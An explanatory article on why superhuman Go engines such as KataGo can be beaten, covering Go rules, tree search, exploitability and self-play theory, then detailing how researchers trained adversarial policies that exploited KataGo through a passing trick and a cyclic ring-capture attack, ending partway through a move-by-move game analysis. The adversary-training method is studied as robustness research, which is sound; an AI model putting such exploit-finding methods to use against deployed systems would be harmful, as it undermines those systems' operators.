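# Superhuman game-playing AI and worst-case robustness

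## Playing strength, worst-case performance and how Go engines work

For about ten years, computer programs have played Go, a two-player board game, better than any human. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, is among the strongest, and professionals use it to study their own games. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that one of them, a strong amateur, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

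The claim that KataGo is stronger than every human is about average-case performance, which is how well a system does against the opponents it ordinarily meets. The nine-stone defeat concerns worst-case performance, or robustness, which is how well the system does against the opponent that is worst for it. The two facts are consistent because a program can do extremely well on average and badly in the worst case. Understanding how this happens in Go takes a few of the rules and some knowledge of how the engines choose their moves.

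### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but they can be captured. The empty points directly next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

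A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture even when the opponent moves first. A player usually achieves this by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill either one first because a stone played there would have no liberties. A group is generally dead if it cannot make two eyes, escape, or capture the stones around it. Its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game because the opponent does not need to capture them right away.

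Much of the skill in Go lies in telling living groups from dead ones long before play settles the question, and a mistake can lose many points. Under the scoring that computer programs commonly use, a player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the empty points they surround, called territory. If a group of thirty stones dies, thirty points pass from one player to the other and the margin changes by sixty, which is more than the lead in most games between good players.

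A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or call a referee. Programs playing each other need a rule that doesn't depend on agreement, so Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board automatically. This version removes a dead stone at the end only if it lies inside an enemy group that is safe beyond any doubt. Otherwise the stone counts as alive, and the opponent can't count the territory around it. A player who passes too soon can therefore lose a game that two humans would have scored as a win.

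Black moves first, so White receives compensation points called komi. Players now consider a komi of about 7.5 points fair. A clearly weaker player takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move, and White gives up most or all of the komi. Two stones are worth roughly 18 points. The traditional maximum is nine stones, the handicap a teacher gives a pupil.

### How an AlphaZero-style engine chooses a move

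Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no program can calculate the game to its end. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, relied instead on a learned judgement of positions and limited look-ahead. KataGo follows the same design.

The judgement comes from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers are set during training. Its input is the current position, recent moves and the rules in force. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position. In KataGo, these are strictly two output branches, or heads, of a single network, and they share most of their layers. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already comparable to one of the hundred best players in Europe when it plays the move the policy network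 proposes, without looking ahead.

Looking ahead adds a great deal to this. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree with the current position at its root and possible continuations as its branches, and it adds one position at a time. Each addition starts with a walk down from the root. At every position x where it is the engine's own turn, the walk takes the move c for which the following sum is largest:

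Q(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

N is the number of positions the search has examined so far at or below a given point in the tree. Q(c) is the average value estimate of the positions examined at or below c, P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, and α is a constant. The first term steers the walk towards moves that have looked good so far, and the second steers it towards moves that the policy network gives a high probability but the search has examined little. When it is the opponent's turn, the walk takes the move that is best for the opponent by the same formula. The walk stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network then evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the average for every position along the path.

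To illustrate the second term with invented numbers, let α be 1 and suppose the search has examined 101 positions, so the square root is 10. Move A has a probability of 0.6 from the policy network and 60 examined positions below it, so its bonus is 0.6 × 10 / 61, or about 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.01 and the search has not tried it, so its bonus is 0.01 × 10 / 1, also 0.10. The choice then depends on Q. KataGo gives an unexamined move a provisional Q somewhat below the average for the position it is played from, so the search will probably not try B yet. The search does eventually try moves to which the policy network gives a low probability, but only after putting much of its effort into other moves.

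When the engine has used up its allowance of visits for a turn, it picks a move with a probability that rises steeply with N(c), so in practice it mostly plays the move it has examined most. This allowance is the main setting for an engine's strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits a move. At ten million it is far beyond them, though a single move then takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Even so, for most of a game the search stops well before the game's end, and its evaluation is an average of the value network's estimates at the positions where it stopped.

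The network learns through self-play, in which the program plays many games against itself and the search chooses the moves for both sides. Training then moves the policy network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and the value network's estimates closer to the games' actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for the next round of training. KataGo's designers added several refinements to this cycle. For example, during training the network also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up learning but is not used to choose moves. Training the version that Wang and colleagues studied took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, and members of the public still donate computing time to train KataGo.

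Only the network's inputs and the rules in this recipe are specific to Go. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) expresses most established methods of this family as a single procedure that runs for a given number of simulations and has interchangeable parts, including a prior over moves and a value estimate.

### Measuring ordinary strength

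A win rate is an average over the opponents a player has faced, weighted by the number of games against each. It can therefore change with a different set of opponents, even if the player stays the same.

Elo ratings take the strength of a player's opponents into account. Each player has a single number R, and the expected score of player A against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 to about 91 per cent, so beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. Using a single number per player assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be the favourite against C. Elo ratings therefore cannot represent three players where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Li and colleagues, who compared search methods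 across more than 400 games, chose other ranking methods partly for this reason. A rating earned against opponents who all play more or less normal Go also has to be extrapolated to predict results against one who does not.

Go engines are clearly stronger than humans in normal play. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both on even terms. It is harder to say how large the gap has since become. The best recent evidence is a July 2026 match in Seoul, where Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Shin chose the handicap himself. Son reported for a Korean newspaper that Shin thought an even game was hopeless for a human and that three stones would make him the favourite.

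Shin won the match 2–1. He resigned the first game after 245 moves, won the second by 4.5 points and, according to The Korea Times, won the third by 11.5. The conditions favoured him beyond the two-stone handicap. He had five hours a game, while KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds. It also could not compute while Shin was thinking, as Yangcheng Evening News reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed for *go lives*, said the organisers had toned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. These restrictions presumably weakened the engine, but probably not to human level. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation here means roughly a visit, that is six times the search at which Wang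 and colleagues already rated an older KataGo well above the best humans.

KataGo gained points on Shin in every game, including the two it lost. Shin began each game about 18.5 points ahead. By the broadcast's estimate, he was 28.8 points behind when he resigned the first, so KataGo had gained about 47 points. It gained 14 in the second game and 7 in the third. These figures are not an exact measure of the gap in strength, because a player with a lead will often give up points to keep the position simple, and Morse thought Shin was doing so deliberately. In the second game, for instance, Shin followed a known corner sequence of more than fifty moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

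Shin had studied KataGo for months before the match, but he won with sound Go of a very high order. Morse told Lantz that neither win involved the cyclic attack, a way of beating Go engines by capturing a ring-shaped group whose danger they misjudge. The match is therefore evidence about ordinary strength, though three games are weak evidence. Shin had said beforehand, according to International Business Times in *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, that he had never beaten an AI of similar strength in practice, even with two stones. Afterwards he still would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently at that handicap. Morse's figures for the Chinese engine FineArt may explain his caution, since it gives professionals the same two stones in casual games and wins about nine times in ten.

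The best human player can win some games against a superhuman Go engine by playing well with a two-stone handicap. An amateur who gives the engine a nine-stone handicap and still wins must be doing something that handicap stones do not measure.

### Best responses and exploitability

What the scale leaves out has a standard definition in game theory. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses, and fix one player's strategy π. The best response to π is the strategy that scores highest against it. Write u(σ, π) for the average payoff that an opponent using strategy σ gets against π, and v for what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

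exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against this player than it could win against perfect play. In a game of this kind, the strategies with zero exploitability are those that make up a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, v is 0 because the game is symmetrical. Suppose that nine out of ten players in a club always play rock and the tenth always plays scissors. A newcomer who always plays paper averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8 a game, compared with +0.1 for always playing rock and −0.9 for always playing scissors. Paper is therefore the best response to the club, and any method that adjusts play to results within the club would arrive at paper. But always playing paper loses every game to scissors,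 so its exploitability is 1, the highest the game allows.

A player who picks each of the three moves at random with equal probability averages 0 in the club, well behind the newcomer. But this player also averages 0 against everyone else, including an opponent who knows the strategy, and so has an exploitability of 0. Paper ranks first on average-case performance, while random play ranks first on worst-case performance. Which ranking matters depends on the opponents a player will face. Lantz observes that perfect poker play cannot lose to a clever opponent in the long run but wins a good deal less than it could against a bad one.

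In theory, the definition is easy to apply to Go. A half-point in the komi rules out draws, and if two perfect players alternate colours, each wins half the games. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, v is then 0.5. An opponent who beats an engine in 90 per cent of games therefore shows that the engine's exploitability is at least 0.4, though another opponent might do better still. Computing the exact figure requires finding the true best response, which is feasible in some small games but, as Wang and colleagues point out, infeasible in Go. An unsuccessful search for a winning opponent proves little, because it may have missed one.

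KataGo's exploitability is above zero, as it is for every engine, because perfect play is out of reach for any program. The more useful questions are how much effort it takes to find an engine's weaknesses and how much skill it takes to use them. One would expect KataGo to lose to a higher-rated engine that simply plays better Go. Wang and colleagues looked instead for an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats easily. In a rock-paper-scissors club full of rock players, someone who always plays scissors would similarly beat a newcomer who always plays paper, but lose to the rock players whom the newcomer beats.

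## Why self-play was expected to remove weaknesses, and where the argument fails

Self-play gave people good reason to expect that nobody would find a simple way to beat KataGo. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the program and always trying to win. If the program has a habit that loses games, the opponent can win by exploiting it. Training on those losses then teaches the program to drop the habit. Wang and colleagues accepted much of this argument. They assumed that self-play had already found the easy exploits, and chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat.

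An evenly matched opponent also makes learning efficient, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). By the Elo formula, a program that is 800 points stronger than its training opponent scores 99.0 per cent, and gaining another 100 points raises this only to 99.4, so the program can learn little from its results about whether it has improved. Against an equal opponent, the same gain raises the score from 50 to 64 per cent. Self-play keeps the opponent as strong as the learner at every stage, and Balduzzi and colleagues count Go and chess among its successes.

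A mathematical result also supports the hope, though it concerns an idealised form of self-play that is older than any strong game-playing program.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way of solving games. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and in each round both choose the best response to the average of the other's past play. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so this kind of self-play removes every weakness in the limit. Brown's own version differed slightly from the modern one in the order in which the players update their beliefs (Berger 2005).

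Rock-paper-scissors shows how it works. Suppose both players open with rock. Paper is the best response to that record, so both play it twice. The record now contains one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors do equally well. If the players switch moves at each tie, they then play scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. The counts of the three moves never differ by more than two. After 300 rounds, each move makes up a third of the record to within half a percentage point, and a player who picked moves at random from that record would have an exploitability below 0.01.

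Now suppose each player responds only to the opponent's latest move. The players switch from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, and from scissors back to rock. Every new strategy beats the one before it, so a chart of results against the previous version would show steady success. But after 300 rounds the current strategy still plays a single move every time, and its exploitability is still 1.

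Unlike the simpler procedure, fictitious play responds to the opponent's whole history, and its result is the average over that history. Its move in any one round is just as predictable. Neural network training normally keeps only the final network, so *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) treats the behaviour of the final strategy as the important question. If both players keep making small changes to their strategies that raise their own payoffs, the current strategies circle the equilibrium without reaching it, although their average over time converges.

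The guarantee also depends on the type of game. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) describes a game that Lloyd Shapley constructed in 1963, in which fictitious play never converges. Shapley's game has two players with three moves each, and it is not zero-sum. Go is zero-sum, so the guarantee covers it.

### From single moves to whole games

A strategy for Go is a plan that gives a move for every position that could arise. The original form of fictitious play treats each strategy as a single option, and even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that differ in behaviour. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) describes an equivalent procedure whose computation per round grows only in proportion to the number of states in the game. However, it still has to compute something at every state in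 every round, which is impossible in a game the size of Go.

For large games they therefore proposed an approximate version. Each player learns a best response by trial and error from sampled games against the opponent's average strategy, and separately learns to imitate the average of its own past play. The convergence proof for the underlying process still holds with approximate best responses if their errors shrink towards zero as training continues. A program that samples games can meet this condition in positions it visits often, but it has little data to reduce the error in positions it almost never visits.

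Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built this procedure from neural networks and tested it on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting that is small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Their program approached an equilibrium. They also trained DQN, a standard learning method, by ordinary self-play, and its final strategy was highly exploitable. This was expected, because DQN settles on one action for each situation and good poker requires some randomness. But the average of DQN's play over the whole of training did not approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver attributed this to the training data, which came from very similar games and covered only "a narrow distribution of states". Their own program diverged when it averaged over only its recent play instead of a sample from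 its whole history.

Go suits self-play better than poker does, because both players can see the whole board. Heinrich and Silver note that in finite two-player zero-sum games of this kind, even answering only the latest opponent leads to an equilibrium if each best response is exact. When only one move remains, the right move does not depend on the opponent's strategy, so the first round of best responses gets all such positions right. The second round then gets the positions with two moves remaining right, because the replies are now correct, and the process works back to the start of the game. A game of at most n moves therefore needs at most n rounds, without averaging or a long memory.

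This argument only works if each round finds the best move in every position, including those that neither player would currently enter. An ordinary best response has to choose well only in positions that arise against the current opponent. If training corrects only those positions, a program can fix one fault while introducing another elsewhere, and successive versions can again beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

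### Do strong players stop forming cycles?

A program that beats its predecessor has made real progress only if it has not become worse against other opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that self-play assumes it has not, which is correct when strength is transitive. They call a game transitive if the result between programs v and w equals f(v) − f(w), where f is a rating, and cyclic if every program's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. They proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between programs is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Improving against one opponent helps against all opponents in the transitive part, but in the cyclic part it means doing worse against another.

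Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, a mostly cyclic game. Two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas, the higher bid takes each area, and whoever takes more areas wins. Given the same training budget, the final program from self-play did worse than the output of three methods that trained new programs against mixtures of earlier ones. Much of the deficit seems to have come from discarding the earlier programs. When the researchers counted every program self-play had produced, instead of only the last, it slightly outperformed two of the three alternatives.

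Colonel Blotto may be a poor guide to Go, where Elo ratings predict results fairly well. The most developed argument for optimism is in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposes that all the strategies of a game that people enjoy playing, arranged by strength, form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, and very wide in the middle. It narrows again towards perfect play, because strong players have fewer distinct styles that work.

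Go provably has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in the middle range of skill, each of which beats the next. Two players could each use their own half of the board to send a number, coded in the order in which they place their stones. With about 180 points on each side, each player can send at least 2^1000 different numbers. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table fixed in advance, and the player it lists as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one that produces this cycle. Nobody would play like this, and such strategies would be weak.

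Czarnecki and colleagues show that a program improves reliably if it has to beat a group of opponents that covers all the styles at some level. Their hypothesis that the range of styles narrows near perfect play implies that this group can shrink as play gets stronger. If strength were completely transitive, a single opponent, as in self-play, would be enough. In simulations on strategies sampled from real games, training that started from the weakest strategies cycled when the group was small, and nearly always reached the best strategy once the group passed a critical size. A program that starts with good search and a well-designed network might begin above the level where styles vary most and avoid most of the cycles.

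The evidence that cycles shrink among the strongest players is weaker than the proof that long cycles exist among players of middling skill. For most games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, and some were set up to lose. They studied Go only on a 3×3 board. None of the sampled players had been trained to defeat a particular strong opponent. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) later found that programs trained for the video game StarCraft II did not follow the pattern of board games such as Hex. Among the StarCraft II programs, the number of cycles correlated strongly with playing strength.

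The version of the hypothesis also matters. In the simplest version, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games are not this orderly, and they replace the layers with clusters. They compute a Nash equilibrium for the whole sample of strategies, take the strategies it uses as the top cluster, remove them and repeat. A suitable mixture of strategies from a higher cluster at least breaks even against a lower cluster, but a single strategy from the higher cluster can still lose to one from below. The clusters therefore allow for the adversary that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs, which strict layers would rule out.

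Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat a certain set of opponents may return a very weak strategy that happens to beat them, and they mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. They suggest that cycles may cause more problems for learning algorithms than for people. Balduzzi and colleagues add that results from a finite set of players can never rule out a hidden cycle. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper, and not scissors, would conclude that paper is simply better.

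### An equilibrium exists, but training may not find it

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, so an unexploitable way to play Go exists. Robinson later proved that fictitious play approaches such a strategy if it runs for long enough, but this may take more computation than any computer can perform.

Researchers measure progress by the gap, which is the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) states that the classical proofs imply the gap after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of options the players have. In rock-paper-scissors this is t^(−1/4), so a gap ten times smaller could take 10,000 times as many rounds. Tic-tac-toe has 10^567 plans, which puts the exponent so close to zero that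 the bound is useless.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of t^(−1/2) for games of any size. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that researchers have confirmed the conjecture for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. In 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found games that violate it if ties are broken in the worst possible way. Yuanhao Wang later constructed a game with ten options for each player in which the rate is no better than t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k+1)² − 5 options in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/k). With k = 10 the game has 116 options, and making the gap ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many rounds.

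These games are artificial, and nobody has shown that Go resembles them. But the games do show that a proof of convergence is weak evidence of what a real training run will achieve.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) introduced software that computes exact exploitability for five large games and used it to compare more than 7,000 training runs. Methods derived from fictitious play and two other equilibrium-finding procedures did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, which simply make actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. Simple training therefore works better than its theoretical reputation suggests. But the comparison only ranks the methods against one another, and even the top-ranked method can produce an exploitable player.

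Another line of work tries to stop the final strategy from circling by pulling it towards a slow-moving reference strategy. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this on games so small that he knew every equilibrium in advance. With the default settings from earlier work, two of the games failed to converge and ended with exploitabilities between 0.18 and 0.33. Smaller learning steps brought these below 0.001. Savcı found a similar sensitivity in larger experiments with neural networks. When the reference was a snapshot of the strategy, renewed every 200 updates, 10 of 40 runs collapsed into an exploitable strategy, while none of 40 did with a running average of comparable age. Both papers are single-author preprints, so the exact figures need confirmation. Both researchers could detect the failures because they could compute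 or closely estimate a best response, but the developers of a Go engine have no exact check of this kind.

### Positions that self-play does not reach

In Go, self-play most clearly fails the requirement of accuracy in every reachable position. A network trains on the positions that arise in its own games, and the same network guides both sides, so they share its errors. Suppose the value network wrongly rates a threatened group as safe. The search then finds little value in attacking or defending the group, so it usually survives to the end of the game, and the result reinforces the wrong estimate.

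Such an error matters little in ordinary play. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine misjudges one self-play position in ten million, and a game lasts 250 moves. The chance of meeting the error in a game is 250 in 10,000,000, or one in 40,000. Even if the engine loses every one of those games, its expected score against an otherwise equal opponent falls only from 0.5 to 0.4999875, a loss of about a hundredth of an Elo point. It would take about 1.6 billion games for the random variation in a match score to shrink to the size of this effect. But an opponent who knows how to steer the game towards the error will reach it and win in nearly every game.

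Training also provides very few examples of the error. Ten million self-play games would contain 2.5 billion positions, and about 250 of them would show it. Engines add some randomness to their self-play so that they try unusual moves, but this can still miss a weakness that takes a long plan to expose. If a plan needs ten particular moves and self-play chooses each of them one time in a hundred, the whole plan will appear in one game in 10^20.

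None of this proves that a given engine has an exploitable weakness. Almost every position in a new game is new to the engine, and it plays most of them superbly because its network generalises from similar positions. An opponent also controls only half the moves, so a misjudged position is harmless if the engine's own moves always lead away from it. An attack works only if the error is large enough to decide the game and the engine plays the moves that lead to it. Copies of the engine are poorly suited to finding such a route because they evaluate the positions along it in the same way. Finding one requires a player that learns from the engine's actual losses and does not start from the engine's own evaluations of which positions are safe.

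## How superhuman Go engines were beaten

The method that beat KataGo came out of research on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) noted that if one player in a two-player game never changes strategy, the other can treat that player as part of the surroundings, like gravity or the floor. Only one player is then learning, so standard trial-and-error methods can be used to look for a best response. They called the resulting strategy an adversarial policy. It is trained only to beat one particular victim by legal play, so it may be very weak against everyone else.

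The victims were humanoid figures in a physics simulator, which another team had trained through self-play against earlier versions of their opponents. In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. A blocker from the same self-play training won 47 per cent of its games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It fell and lay in contorted positions, and the runner failed to reach the line. It trained for 20 million simulated time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victims had needed.

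The runner did better against the adversary when it could not see it. Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's real position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical one. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, although the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Looking unfamiliar was not enough for a blocker to win, since one that lay limp and one that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent of games. The adversary won by adopting particular postures to which the runner's network responded badly.

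These robot victims played below human level and did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues note that an adversary in such games can often win by changing the victim's movements only slightly. A Go engine picks one of a few hundred distinct moves and checks its choice by search, so beating robots was little evidence that Go engines could be beaten.

At DeepMind, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) combined the same idea with tree search in *Approximate Exploitability*. They first tried their method, approximate best response, on games small enough to compute the true best response. In Leduc hold'em and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the learned responses recovered between 86 and 99.6 per cent of the exact exploitability, depending on the game and the victim. They also suggested recording how much training an exploit takes, because a chess program that always resigns and a strong one that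 loses to a single clever line are both maximally exploitable, but the strong program's weakness is much harder to find.

Timbers and colleagues then turned to a retrained copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of this work, in which the learned response won 90 per cent of its Go games against the copy without search and 65 per cent when the copy used 800 visits of search. The second figure is more impressive the stronger the copy was, but the copy had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from comparisons with two weaker open-source programs and with earlier versions of AlphaGo, and their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than the best human. KataGo was a clearer target because its strength was not in doubt and anyone could download it.

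### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but the attack did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who installs an open-source engine has at least this much access.

The adversary was trained with a modified version of AlphaZero's method. In AlphaZero's self-play, the program learns from both sides of every game. The adversary instead played against KataGo and trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn. Training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

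The adversary also uses a modified tree search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, as judged by the searcher's own network. The adversary's search instead draws the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network. Suppose White can set a trap that wins if Black ignores it and loses if Black defends, and Black's policy network gives the defence a 2 per cent probability (an invented figure). An ordinary search that finds the defence rates the trap as a loss. The adversary's search samples the defence in only about one simulation in fifty, so it gives the trap a 98 per cent chance of winning. The adversary can therefore choose generally bad moves that work against KataGo.

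This model of the victim is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A second version of the method ran a complete KataGo search for each of the victim's simulated turns, but that multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the first version, even against victims that did search.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random numbers, partly because they had ruled out copying KataGo's and partly to encourage it to explore unusual play. The network was small, needing about a forty-eighth of the computation per position that KataGo's needs. A random network loses practically every game against KataGo and learns little from the results, so they used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. These were versions of KataGo that its developers had saved throughout its training and published. The adversary moved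 on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50 per cent. It could also learn something from lost games because, like KataGo, it was trained to predict details such as who would own each point at the end.

Wang and colleagues tracked the compute used for the attack as well as its win rate, because simply training KataGo for longer would also produce a program that beat the old version.

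### The passing attack and the fix

Training the first adversary took 20.4 days on one V100 chip, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary secures one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo. It scatters a few stones inside KataGo's area, where any human would call them dead, and then passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones stay on the board because KataGo's surrounding groups are not yet guaranteed to survive. The empty points around those stones border both colours, so they count for neither player. The adversary scores its whole corner, while KataGo scores little more than the stones it has placed.

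In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's final move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, but KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the game. On this view, KataGo had sensibly stopped playing once the game was over, and the adversary won through a technicality of computer scoring.

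Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was playing under rules it had trained on. Its training varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current ones as an input, and no other rule set was more common than this one. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. The outcome was not too hard for a neural network to predict either, since the adversary's much smaller network predicted a win rate of 98.6 per cent in these games and the actual rate was 98.8. Gleave, McLean and colleagues add that the way humans score games is not built into KataGo, so its safety under human rules was largely luck.

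These replies show that passing was a real mistake, but the attack never beat a superhuman player. With eight visits a move, KataGo won about 85 per cent of its games against the usual form of the adversary, and from 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman only at around 128 visits. Without search, KataGo was vulnerable even to much cruder play. A program that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White, mostly because of komi.

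The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that the engine cannot pass until the only legal moves left are inside territory that it cannot lose even if it passes for the rest of the game. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired engine. The repaired engine was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

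The repair created another weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses the stones. The right move is often to pass, which the repaired engine isn't allowed to do. In one position that Wang and colleagues analysed, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the repaired one has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. A separate adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. It beat the repaired engine but lost to the original. Because an attack on the repaired engine might only be exploiting the repair, any later attack had to work on the original too.

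### The cyclic attack

With passing ruled out, the researchers started again with a longer curriculum. It had 28 stages, beginning with a very early version of KataGo and ending with the strongest network of the time at 131,072 visits a move.

The adversary developed its final attack in stages. After about 220 million training steps, it could beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were running out of liberties. These groups usually did not form a ring, and KataGo could still save them until shortly before the capture, so a moderate amount of search was enough to avoid the loss. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly captured rings, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. By the end of training, at 545 million steps, it had learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves before it happened.

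The finished adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, a clearly superhuman setting, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7 per cent). It won 973 of 1,000 (97.3 per cent) against the original engine at the same setting, so the attack did not depend on the repair. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help. It also won more than half its games against KataGo at far higher settings.

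If the two sides are otherwise equally placed, a win rate of 97.3 per cent means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. The maximum in Go is 0.5, which is the exploitability of a program that resigns on its first move. As Timbers and colleagues' chess example suggests, the computation needed to find the exploit is then more informative than the score. Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 days on one V100, about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played only about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but the later games took more computation because the victim was searching so much. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's training computation, already won 94 per cent of games against the repaired engine at 4,096 visits. The attack took much less computation than building KataGo, but far too much for someone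 to have stumbled on it with a home computer.

### One game, move by move

A Go expert on the team analysed one of the adversary's typical wins in detail. The adversary played White, and KataGo played Black with the passing fix and 1,600 visits.

White's opening was poor. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that any experienced player would judge dead. Elsewhere, White placed most of its stones on the second and third lines from the edge, where they claim little territory. Black took the centre and soon had a lead that looked decisive.

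At move 74, White began to use its apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it drew Black into surrounding them with a chain that formed a closed ring, while other white stones gradually closed in on the ring from outside. If White could fill the ring's last liberties before Black captured either the white stones inside it or those around it, White would capture the entire ring.

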